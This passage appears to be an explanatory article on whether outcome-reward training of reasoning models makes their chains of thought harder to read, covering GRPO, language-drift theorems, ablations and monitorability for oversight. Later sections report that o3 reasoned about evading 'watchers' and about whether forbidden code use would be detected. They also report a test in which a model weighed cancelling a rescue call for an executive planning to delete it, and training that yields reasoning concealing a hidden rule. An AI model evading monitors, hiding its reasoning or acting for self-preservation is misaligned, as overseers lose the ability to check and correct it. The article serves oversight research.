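# Does training language models for performance make their written reasoning harder to read?

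## How reasoning models are trained, and what readable reasoning means

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers a question. On a hard mathematics problem, the chain of thought can be thousands of words long and include false starts and corrections. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such systems as mainstream.

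People read a model's reasoning text to check what the model is doing, or have another model read it. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is typical for one AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning text. Checking the reasoning this way requires text that a reader can follow, but the training that produces reasoning models mostly rewards right answers.

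### Why written steps add computation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass the sequence through a fixed stack of layers on each run. A result computed in a higher layer can reach a lower layer only through a written token, which becomes part of the input to the next run. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

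In a shell game with five cups, one ball and a long list of swaps, a model that must name the final cup immediately has to work through the whole list within its fixed number of layers. If it can write down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to work out one swap per step, however long the list is.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyze this mathematically in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, the number of operations a transformer can do one after another is limited by its depth (its number of layers). With T written steps, that number can grow to T. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which very shallow logic circuits can handle. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can.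 If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model is still limited to problems in AC⁰.

They also trained small transformers, with and without written steps, on four tasks. One was modular addition, which a model can do in parallel. The other three, including composing permutations (the general form of the shell game), seem to require sequential work. On those three, models without written steps needed many layers or failed, while models with written steps succeeded once they had a few layers. These experiments are useful because the theorems cover only what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, not whether ordinary training finds those parameters.

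Large models still have a good deal of room to compute without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) measures the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an interpretable step such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, it puts the upper limit at 4,490 sequential elementary operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Nobody knows how much useful reasoning fits within these limits. Models also reason better without writing as their underlying base models improve, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

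None of this makes the written steps readable. Korbak and colleagues concede that the tokens could in principle have meanings no human can decode, even if the model needs them. They expect ordinary language by default because of how models are trained.

### From imitation to reward

Developers usually train a reasoning model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, most of it written by people. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate chosen examples, including worked solutions with the reasoning written out. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The order can vary. For example, DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open model.

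Pretraining and fine-tuning both pull the model towards text that people write, or at least choose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the result a "natural language prior", and it is their main reason to expect readable reasoning. Reinforcement learning adds a separate incentive to make the chain of thought useful for solving hard problems. The researchers judged that this incentive had so far shaped the text less than pretraining had, but warned that a large increase in reasoning training could change this.

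The usual reward at this stage is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. In mathematics, a program compares the answer with a known solution, and in coding, it runs the submitted code against tests. Training on answers that a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### One step of group-based reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method for this stage, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The model receives a question and writes several complete attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used 16 per question. A checker gives each attempt a score r, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software then computes an "advantage" A for each attempt by comparing it with the rest of its group:

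A = (r − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the question is what 18 pens cost if a pack of 6 costs 4 dollars, and the model writes four attempts.

| Attempt | Reasoning | Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 pens make 3 packs. 3 packs cost 3 × 4 = 12. | 12 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 18 pens make 4 packs. 4 packs cost 4 × 4 = 16. | 16 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
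| 3 | 18÷6 三包, x4, yes yes 12 | 12 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 6 with 4, pack pack, 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean score is 0.5. Every score differs from it by 0.5, so the group's standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

The software now applies each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of attempts 1 and 3 become more probable in their contexts and those of attempts 2 and 4 become less probable. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes an alternative, notes that GRPO "assigns uniform credit to every step". The stray "yes yes" in attempt 3 gets the same +1 as the multiplication beside it. Attempt 2 is in clear English and goes wrong at one number, but all of its tokens get −1. Nothing scores the wording, so attempts 1 and 3 get the same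 reward even though an English reader can easily follow only one of them.

How strongly each attempt changes the model depends on how rare success is. If a share p of the attempts is right, each right one gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). With one success in four, the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. With one in sixteen, the success gets +3.87. A lucky solution to a hard problem therefore has a strong influence on the model, whatever style it is written in. When all attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) aims to fix this weakness.

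The full method also limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability, which keeps training stable, and it usually penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. This penalty affects wording, but it measures only distance from the copy, not whether a person can follow the text. When training R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the copy with the newest model every 400 steps, so the reference point moved during training. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but this reward did not depend on how the reasoning was worded. The model's wording could therefore move away from ordinary language, which is known as language drift, without reducing its reward.

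### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

"Readable reasoning" can mean several things. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note saying a professor favours option B. The model would have picked A without the note, but instead it picks B and writes: "Option B matches the dates in the passage, so the answer is B." This explanation is legible because anyone can follow it, but it is not faithful because it leaves out the note that changed the answer. An overseer also can't tell from it whether the model defers to authority.

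*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines legibility as whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, even if that reasoning is bad or irrelevant to the answer. On its legibility scale from 0 to 4, a chain of thought written entirely in a different language from the question scores 0. Coverage is a separate score for whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer. The same foreign-language text can get full marks for coverage if no steps are missing. It may well be faithful too, and a monitor that knows the language could use it.

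Faithfulness is harder to establish, because it concerns the match between the text and the computation inside the model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, require that the model's internal states encode the content of a written step and that this encoding help cause the output. Emmons and colleagues doubt that current tools can measure faithfulness directly, so they prefer to study what a reader can learn from the text.

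The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Li and colleagues make this testable by asking whether a given monitor can detect a given behaviour, on cases it has not seen before, more accurately than a simple baseline. The result can differ between two monitors reading the same text.

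Li and colleagues also show that reasoning can have some of these properties without others. In one study, open-weight models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three language models judged the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and even the reference answer. For one of the models, the jury's verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. The jury accepted, for instance, a readable but wrong argument that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program overflow its memory, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for signals chosen at random. This modest difference shows some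 connection between the written reasoning and the model's computation, but it does not prove that the reasoning was faithful.

Their other study resembles the professor's note. A monitor correctly identified which answers a hint from an authority had changed, but a rule based only on the final answers did just as well. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the effect. A monitor can therefore succeed without the reasoning text contributing anything, so its success is poor evidence that the text is faithful.

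### Three ways to remove a chain of thought

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system and compares the result with the intact version. The statement "removing chain-of-thought did not yield performance gains" could describe three different ablations, and a change in accuracy means something different in each.

| What the experimenter removes | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
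|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for readable reasoning, during training | The reward was holding performance back | The reward was helping the model learn | Readability cost nothing measurable |
| The written reasoning of a finished model | Writing was getting in the way | The model was making use of the written tokens | The model can solve these problems without writing |
| Readable steps, from training onwards | Developers have a reason to abandon readable steps | Readable steps supply something the substitute lacks | Developers could drop readable steps at no cost in accuracy |

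To test the effect of a readability reward, an experimenter trains one model with the reward and one without it. Both models still write a chain of thought. A common version is a language-consistency reward, which increases with the share of words in the target language. The experimenter has to compare the readability of the models' reasoning as well as their accuracy. If the text did not become harder to read without the reward, the experiment provides little evidence about a trade-off between the two.

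Experimenters can switch off a finished model's reasoning without new training by making it reply at once, which is called a forced answer. A fall in accuracy shows that the reasoning tokens mattered, but not that they mean what they appear to mean, because removing reasoning written in a private code would also lower accuracy. Some of the fall may also occur because the format is unfamiliar to a model that has learned to reason before every answer. A rise is also plausible, because too much reasoning can lower accuracy. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that R1's accuracy on a mathematics problem peaks at a certain length of reasoning and drops substantially beyond it.

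A model trained without readable steps can adapt to their absence. It may learn to answer directly, like the small transformers that Li, Liu and colleagues trained without steps, or it may be given a substitute such as latent reasoning, in which intermediate results stay in internal states or invented symbols. Direct answering removes the extra computation along with the words, while latent reasoning tries to remove only the words. The choice of task matters as much. In the small-transformer experiments, a single layer was enough to tell whether a string of digits held an odd or even number of ones without written steps, so an ablation on that task would have shown no benefit from them.

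## Why a reward for right answers leaves the wording free

Before reasoning models, people supplied nearly all the signals that shaped a language model, by writing text or judging it. Korbak and colleagues argue that outcome rewards break this connection to people, because training shapes the reasoning only through its effect on the answer. They compare the chain of thought to a network's activations, the internal numbers that training also adjusts only for their contribution to the result. They warn that if developers greatly increase this kind of training, it "might no longer incentivise legibility".

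Their evidence came from older experiments on much smaller systems. In one, by Lazaridou and colleagues, language models that played a communication game for reward began to use words in new senses. They could only guess whether the same would happen to a large model that strongly tends to write as people do. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) turns the argument into three theorems and tests part of it on small models.

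### A definition of drift

Sullivan and Koller treat a model π as a table of probabilities. For a prompt x, the model gives a probability π(z, y | x) to every pair of a chain of thought z and an answer y. A second table, P, holds the probabilities with which people would write the same pairs. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs need only that it exists and stays fixed. Language drift is then:

LD(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln[P(z, y | x) ÷ π(z, y | x)]

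The sum over all pairs of reasoning and answer is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another, given here in nats. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. It grows when the model gives a low probability to something people often write, and it is infinite if the model never writes something that people sometimes write.

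Because the pairs include answers, a change in the answers counts as language drift even if the wording stays the same. The sum is also weighted by human probabilities, so the measure changes a lot when human text disappears from a model's output but only a little when odd text appears alongside it.

### The three theorems

In the proofs, a run of reinforcement learning is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. A run of supervised fine-tuning is any sequence whose cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the example texts, never rises. The proofs also assume that texts have a maximum length, and that people, datasets and models give every possible text at least a tiny probability.

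Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under an outcome reward (Theorem 1). They imagine an extreme model that responds to each prompt with the chain of thought a person would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be right. They then blend this model with the starting model, giving the extreme model more and more weight. Every blend earns at least as much reward as the starting model, because no model answers better than the extreme one. As the extreme model's weight increases, the probability of human-like reasoning shrinks towards zero and drift grows without limit.

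This shows that such models exist and that the reward does not rule them out. It does not show that training reaches them, because the definition of a run leaves out both how training moves from one model to the next and the penalty GRPO usually includes for moving away from a reference copy. Sullivan and Koller state that outcome rewards permit drift but do not in themselves cause it.

**Under supervised fine-tuning, drift has a finite upper limit (Theorem 2).** If a model came to give almost no probability to texts like the examples, its cross-entropy would rise sharply, which is ruled out by the definition of a run. The model therefore stays within a fixed distance of the examples, which are themselves a fixed distance from human writing because the dataset does not change.

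But the limit can be enormous. It depends on the largest ratio of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the dataset. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each twice as likely in human writing as in the dataset, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. A limit that large doesn't keep text readable, and if the examples are hard to read, fine-tuning teaches the model to write like them. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run can drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

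This may even be common in practice. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because the theorem's limit holds for one dataset and is higher for a stranger one. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured distance from the starting model, not from human writing.

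**Theorem 3: a cap on drift is also a cap on reward.** For any finite cap a developer sets, some looser cap allows a higher reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be right. People sometimes give other answers, so this model has infinite drift. Blending a little of it into the best model under a finite cap raises the reward. Since no model under the cap can do better than the best one, the blend must exceed the cap.

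Sullivan and Koller conclude from this that people may be unable to keep reasoning monitorable without losing performance on the hardest tasks. The theorem alone is not enough to support that conclusion, as a small calculation shows.

### A worked case

Suppose that on some set of questions, people write readable steps 90% of the time and answer correctly 80% of the time, whatever steps they write. The table compares them with several imaginary models whose answers also don't depend on the steps.

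| Writer | Readable steps | Right answers | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 80% | 0 |
| Model with human steps and better answers | 90% | 99% | 0.43 |
| Model with human steps and nearly perfect answers | 90% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Model with unreadable steps half the time | 50% | 80% | 0.37 |
| Model with unreadable steps almost always | 1% | 80% | 3.82 |

The model that answers 99% of questions correctly writes its steps just as people do, so the steps add nothing to its drift. The answers add 0.8 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.01), which is −0.17 + 0.60 = 0.43. At 99.9% they add 0.88, although no wording has changed, because all of this "language drift" comes from the model making fewer mistakes than people do.

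In the bottom row, the answers match the human ones and only the steps differ. The steps add 0.9 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.99), which is 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.82. The unreadable steps leave this model's reward exactly what it would have been with readable ones, as Theorem 1 allows.

A cap of 0.4 nats would exclude the readable model that gets 99% of answers right but allow the model that writes unreadable steps half the time. Theorem 3 shows that a model can't be right more often than people while behaving exactly like them, answers included. It therefore does not show that high reward requires unreadable text.

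Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. In response, they consider a problem that people usually get wrong, where people mostly write flawed reasoning followed by wrong answers. If a model kept the human reasoning but improved the answers, it would write flawed reasoning followed by right answers. They argue that this is also drift, because the words would have lost their original meaning.

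One of their own models did something like this when asked how many friends Lily and Amy have together if Lily made 50 and Amy made 20 more than Lily. The model wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, which is false, then added 20 and correctly answered 120. The 100 is a sensible intermediate result, since each girl has 50 friends before Amy's extra 20 are counted, but the model mislabeled it as Lily's total.

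The reply has two gaps. First, a right answer after flawed reasoning can also mean that the model worked out the answer internally and didn't use what it wrote. The written reasoning would then be unfaithful, but its words would keep their usual meaning. Second, a model can improve its answers by writing better reasoning in ordinary language, and the definition can count this as a large departure from human language. Suppose 1% of people find the right argument for a hard problem and 99% write a flawed one, while a model writes the right argument 99% of the time. By the formula, this model has drifted 4.50 nats, more than the model in the table with almost entirely unreadable steps, yet a reader could follow every sentence it writes.

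Sullivan and Koller also concede that they have not shown how quickly the achievable reward rises as drift increases. On some tasks, very little drift may be enough to reach a reward that a developer would accept.

### What limiting drift costs in practice

Sullivan and Koller point out that DeepSeek's report that a language-consistency reward slightly lowered performance fits Theorem 3. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on competition mathematics and limited drift in two different ways.

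One way was the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, at a weak and a strong setting. The other was tandem training, in which the model being trained and a frozen copy of the starting model write each solution together, with a coin flip at every word boundary to decide which writes next. A checker scores the joint solution, and training updates the model only on the tokens it wrote. If the trained model writes something the copy can't continue sensibly, the joint solution is more likely to fail, so the reward favours text the copy can work with.

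| Training | Problems solved within four attempts, working alone | Starting model's surprise per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| GRPO with a weak penalty | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with a strong penalty | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 0.118 |

The right-hand column shows how poorly the starting model predicts the trained model's reasoning, so lower numbers mean less drift. The weak penalty made no real difference. The strong one reduced drift but lowered the score by more than five points. Tandem training achieved most of that reduction and scored about the same as ordinary GRPO. The 0.7-point gap between their scores is well within the standard errors of roughly two points.

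How much limiting drift reduces accuracy therefore depends on the method. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, including those that lead to right answers. Jiao and colleagues cite analyses finding that much of the gain in accuracy comes from a small number of tokens where the trained model departs furthest from its base. A penalty strong enough to suppress odd wording is likely to suppress those tokens too. These results come from one small model in one subject, and how well a model predicts text is only a rough measure of how easily a person can read it.

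### New tasks and new wording

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which raises the question of why wording drifts at all. Sullivan and Koller suggest that it depends on whether the task is new to the model. When the starting model can already solve a task some of the time, training only has to make an existing behaviour more frequent, which researchers call sharpening, and the wording can stay the same. If the model has no working approach, training has to find a new one, and the wording can change with it because the reward doesn't constrain the words.

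They tested this on three small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B), which had only been pretrained. The task was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with worked solutions. It is easy for large models, but for models this weak it could stand in for a hard new task. After searching for good settings, they trained each model five times with an outcome reward, using a variant of GRPO, and five times by supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions, for a total of 30 runs.

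They measured legibility by testing how early other models could guess the final answer from the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small chat models from different families read each fragment, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer. A guess counted as a success if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The readers should have been able to guess earlier when the reasoning was easier to follow.

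| Model | Accuracy before training (first answer / last answer) | After outcome reward | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% / 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 2% / 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 41% / 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

A negative difference means the reasoning was less legible after training with an outcome reward than after fine-tuning. The final column compares versions of the models with similar accuracy, so that a model does not look more legible just because it is more accurate.

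The first column needs explaining because an untrained base model does not stop after answering. It invents another question and answers that too, and the scoring program reads only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right 41% of the time, so it could improve its score a great deal just by learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller attribute about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement to this and call it a case of sharpening. Llama and Gemma rarely got either the first or the last answer right, so they had to learn how to do the problems. Only these two models' reasoning became less legible, as the hypothesis predicts.

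In another test, the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training read each run's reasoning. Llama and Gemma runs trained with an outcome reward were worse at reading one another than the fine-tuned runs were, by 0.17 and 0.09. For Qwen, the outcome-reward runs were better by 0.56. Sullivan and Koller infer that each drifting run develops its own peculiarities. If so, another run of the same model trained on the same tasks might not make a good monitor.

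The drift was mild. When a Llama model trained with an outcome reward was asked for the price of grooming a dog, it called the $100 fee "the total cost of the dog", then applied the discount and gave the right answer. Other solutions were stilted and repetitive, but a person can follow most of them easily.

There are other possible explanations for the pattern. The fine-tuned models imitated textbook-style solutions, and the chat models acting as readers may have seen many solutions in that style, which would make the fine-tuned models' solutions easier to predict. The score also depends on where in the text the answer becomes computable. A wordy solution that lists every given number before doing any arithmetic will score lower than a brisk one, even if both are clear. The link between new tasks and drift rests on a comparison of three models, and only one of them, Qwen, had a head start.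 Qwen was also by far the most accurate, and it comes from a different family.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used small models and a single dataset, that there is a gap between this drift and the illegible passages in some frontier models' reasoning, and that they did not test Theorem 3. The experiment modestly supports the idea that outcome rewards loosen wording more than imitation does, but it gives no evidence that the looser wording helped.

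### Drift, accident or compression

Odd wording could appear because nothing prevents it, because training reinforced it by accident, or because it works better than ordinary language. 1a3orn (2025) lists these among six possible explanations in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* and asks what evidence would tell them apart.

1a3orn compares undirected drift in a model's wording to the speech of people isolated on an island for four centuries, whose language changes but need not become better suited to the island. GRPO allows the same drift in a model. The advantages in each group of attempts add up to zero, so a phrase equally common in right and wrong attempts gets no net push on average. In any single batch, however, it may by chance appear more often in the right ones. These chance differences can build up, and nothing in the outcome reward reverses them.

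The comments on a later post by the same writer, *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), offer some support for this. A researcher who had worked on transcripts from OpenAI's o3 reported that the model's words had shifted considerably in meaning during capability training, and that o3's well-known long strings of repeated words seemed to come almost entirely from the safety training that followed. If that is right, outcome rewards caused the shifts in meaning but not most of the repetition.

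GRPO credits all the tokens of a successful attempt equally, so it can accidentally reinforce useless text along with the useful text around it, especially on hard problems. 1a3orn calls the result a spandrel, a term from evolutionary biology for a by-product that serves no function of its own. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), Caleb Biddulph makes the related argument that much of a trained model's reasoning may be left over from earlier training, like a vestigial organ.

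Biddulph's main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. It is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving applicants who say they are Canadian. Early in training, the model sometimes approves a Canadian by chance after writing a few sentences about income and credit history. Training reinforces both the approval and the sentences. In time, the model learns to apply the rule internally when it answers. By then the sentences about income don't help it answer correctly, but they don't hurt either, so the reward creates no pressure to remove them.

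Andy Arditi, who helped build this experiment, tested the idea by making the trained model answer without reasoning first. With its reasoning, the model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time. Without it, the model followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the model mostly didn't need the written reasoning, and attributes the remaining loss to the unfamiliar format. The better result with the adjusted instructions fits that explanation. But a loss of 18 to 26 percentage points is not small for a choice between two options, and the test can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of losing reasoning that the model was using.

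In the same experiments, training tended to make the model mention an attribute more often if mentioning it had been correlated with right answers beforehand, and less often if it had been correlated with wrong ones. For instance, a model that mentions net income will usually favour applicants who have more of it. If the hidden rule is to approve only applicants with a negative net income, mentioning income leads to wrong answers at first, so training favours reasoning that plays it down or leaves it out, and the resulting text is legible but conceals the rule.

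Gibberish can spread the same way. A commenter on 1a3orn's typology quotes Meta's developers, who wrote that gibberish usually lowers reward and so declines early in reinforcement learning. It can increase again later, after some successful attempts happen to contain it.

**Compression into a denser code** produces odd text that is useful, because it lets the model do more thinking in fewer tokens. Long chains of thought are expensive, so developers often add a penalty for length, which directly encourages models to be brief. The best example from 2026 is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which keeps notes in its own algebraic shorthand when it plays the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The notes record where objects are, how they interact and which actions to take in what order. The evaluators could describe what the notation meant,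 so people can sometimes understand a dense code.

Text that looks compressed doesn't always use fewer tokens. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn examined the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty, on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As the reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the names. But its abbreviation "Dg" takes two tokens, while "Dog" takes one. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out in full. The model also made a mistake in Chinese that is typical of people typing on a phonetic keyboard, replacing a character with another that sounds the same. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the hurried notes of human writers in its training data rather than inventing a language. A few passages from one model can't rule out compression elsewhere,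 and leaving out whole words does save tokens.

A quick experiment in *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress language* supports the same conclusion. If models were packing more information into each token, they should use a wider and more even spread of tokens, which means higher entropy. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's reasoning instead had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than reasoning from a version without that training. The post presents this as weak evidence. A model might first drop the stylistic variety of ordinary prose, which lowers entropy, and only later begin to compress its thinking.

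### What happens if someone removes the odd text

The three accounts make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter deletes or rewrites a finished model's odd text. 1a3orn gives the predictions for deleting accidental text and dense code, and the other predictions follow from how each account works.

| Account | Delete the odd text | Rewrite it in ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
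| Undirected drift | Accuracy falls wherever the words carried a needed step | Little change, if the model still understands the ordinary words |
| Accidental reinforcement | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Denser code | A large fall | The text grows longer, and accuracy falls if the rewriting loses information |

Deleting the odd words can't distinguish drift from a denser code, because in both cases the words help the model reach its answer. Rewriting them is more informative, but someone has to know what they mean. 1a3orn proposes testing for drift during training by penalizing the new wording. If it is no better than the old, the penalty should not lower performance. DeepSeek's model performed slightly worse when rewarded for consistent language, which suggests to 1a3orn that drift is not the whole explanation.

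Deleting illegible text from a model's reasoning could lower its accuracy even if the text arose by accident and meant nothing. In an experiment by Arun Jose, accuracy fell considerably when the model had to answer without the illegible parts of its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller, who cite the experiment, take this as a sign that the text was meaningful to the model. Jose, commenting on 1a3orn's typology under the name Jozdien, leans towards a version of the accidental account. The tokens may carry no reasoning, but the model has learned to work with them in place, and text without them is unfamiliar to it. 1a3orn suggests that filler might also help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought, much as a walk helps a person, in which case deleting it would do some harm even though it meant nothing.

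The amount of odd text in that experiment is disputed. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the DeepSeek-R1 part with the same code but a different hosting company, and the average illegibility score dropped from 4.30 to 2.30.

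## How readable the reasoning of trained models is

Few people can read the raw reasoning of the most widely used models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 and read everything it writes, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models on their own servers and give customers summaries of the reasoning. A summary can be in clear English even if the original is hard to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash out of its comparison because their raw reasoning was not available.

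A few outside evaluators see more of the raw reasoning than the public does. In November 2025, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR (2026) had similar access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. Most of the public evidence about closed models therefore consists of excerpts that a developer chose or cleared.

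### Samples from individual models

DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable examples and a reward for language consistency. Such rewards don't remove all the mixing. Although DeepSeek also used one for its later model V3.2, 1a3orn found the Chinese word 至少 ("at least") in the middle of that model's English reasoning, which a reader who knows both languages can still fully understand.

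OpenAI's models also mix languages. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's safety document for the model, reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, made the measurement and found that the foreign words often made sense in context and were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

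Some of the strangest published reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3. nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous writer who reran the R1 experiment, posted a transcript in which o3 wrote "But vantage illusions parted" and "Let's marinade" while working on a chemistry question. nostalgebraist also asked o3 to think about a string of these words until it worked out what they meant. o3 treated them as a puzzle, counting letters and trying a cipher, and then began to produce the same words. It wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times without connecting it to the puzzle.

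nostalgebraist takes this as a sign that the words mean nothing to o3. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who has studied o3's raw reasoning, disagrees: a model that can't explain a word when asked may still be able to use it while reasoning. The words are certainly not rare. Another commenter pointed out that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the model's reasoning as in ordinary web text. 1a3orn then accepted that the odd words are very common, but still thinks that the published examples are cherry-picked.

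Some changes are harder to notice because the sentences look almost normal. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and a researcher at OpenAI, examines o3 during a period of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common, and the model increasingly used them to mean whatever might be checking or grading it, rather than anything in the task. "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, came to stand for almost anything to do with safety or testing. Across five evaluations, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

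Researchers can quickly find a word like "overshadow" by comparing the reasoning with web text, but they needed extensive manual review to spot "watchers". In one excerpt, o3 had been told not to use code for a calculation. While considering whether anyone would find out if it did, it wrote, "They can inspect vantage of conversation". The gist is clear enough, but by the end of this training, the researchers struggled to answer questions as simple as whether the model thought it was in a test.

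After finding odd wording in GPT-5's reasoning, METR looked for it in 81 raw transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found several instances, and limited evidence that they were less common than in GPT-5. In a programming task, the model wrote that some solutions might be invalid because of "banned crates or code illusions". Crates are packages in the programming language Rust, but "code illusions" is not a programming term.

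Another excerpt, "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops", is terse, but anyone who knows the test scenario can follow it. Kyle, an executive who is about to delete the model, is in mortal danger, and the model could cancel the call for help. It never did so in ten runs. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model reasoning about its evaluation environment, so evaluators could evidently still follow that much of the text in mid-2026.

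People who disagree about the causes of odd reasoning agree that Claude models write mostly plain English. Schoen observes that Claude models don't take the small shortcuts that a penalty on length would encourage, such as writing "linter complaining" for "The linter is complaining". nostalgebraist finds the reasoning of Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models much closer to ordinary English than o3's, although some of these models are more capable than o3. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), a forum post, describes how hard it is to reproduce OpenAI-style illegible reasoning in open models.

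### A hosting fault that looked like a training effect

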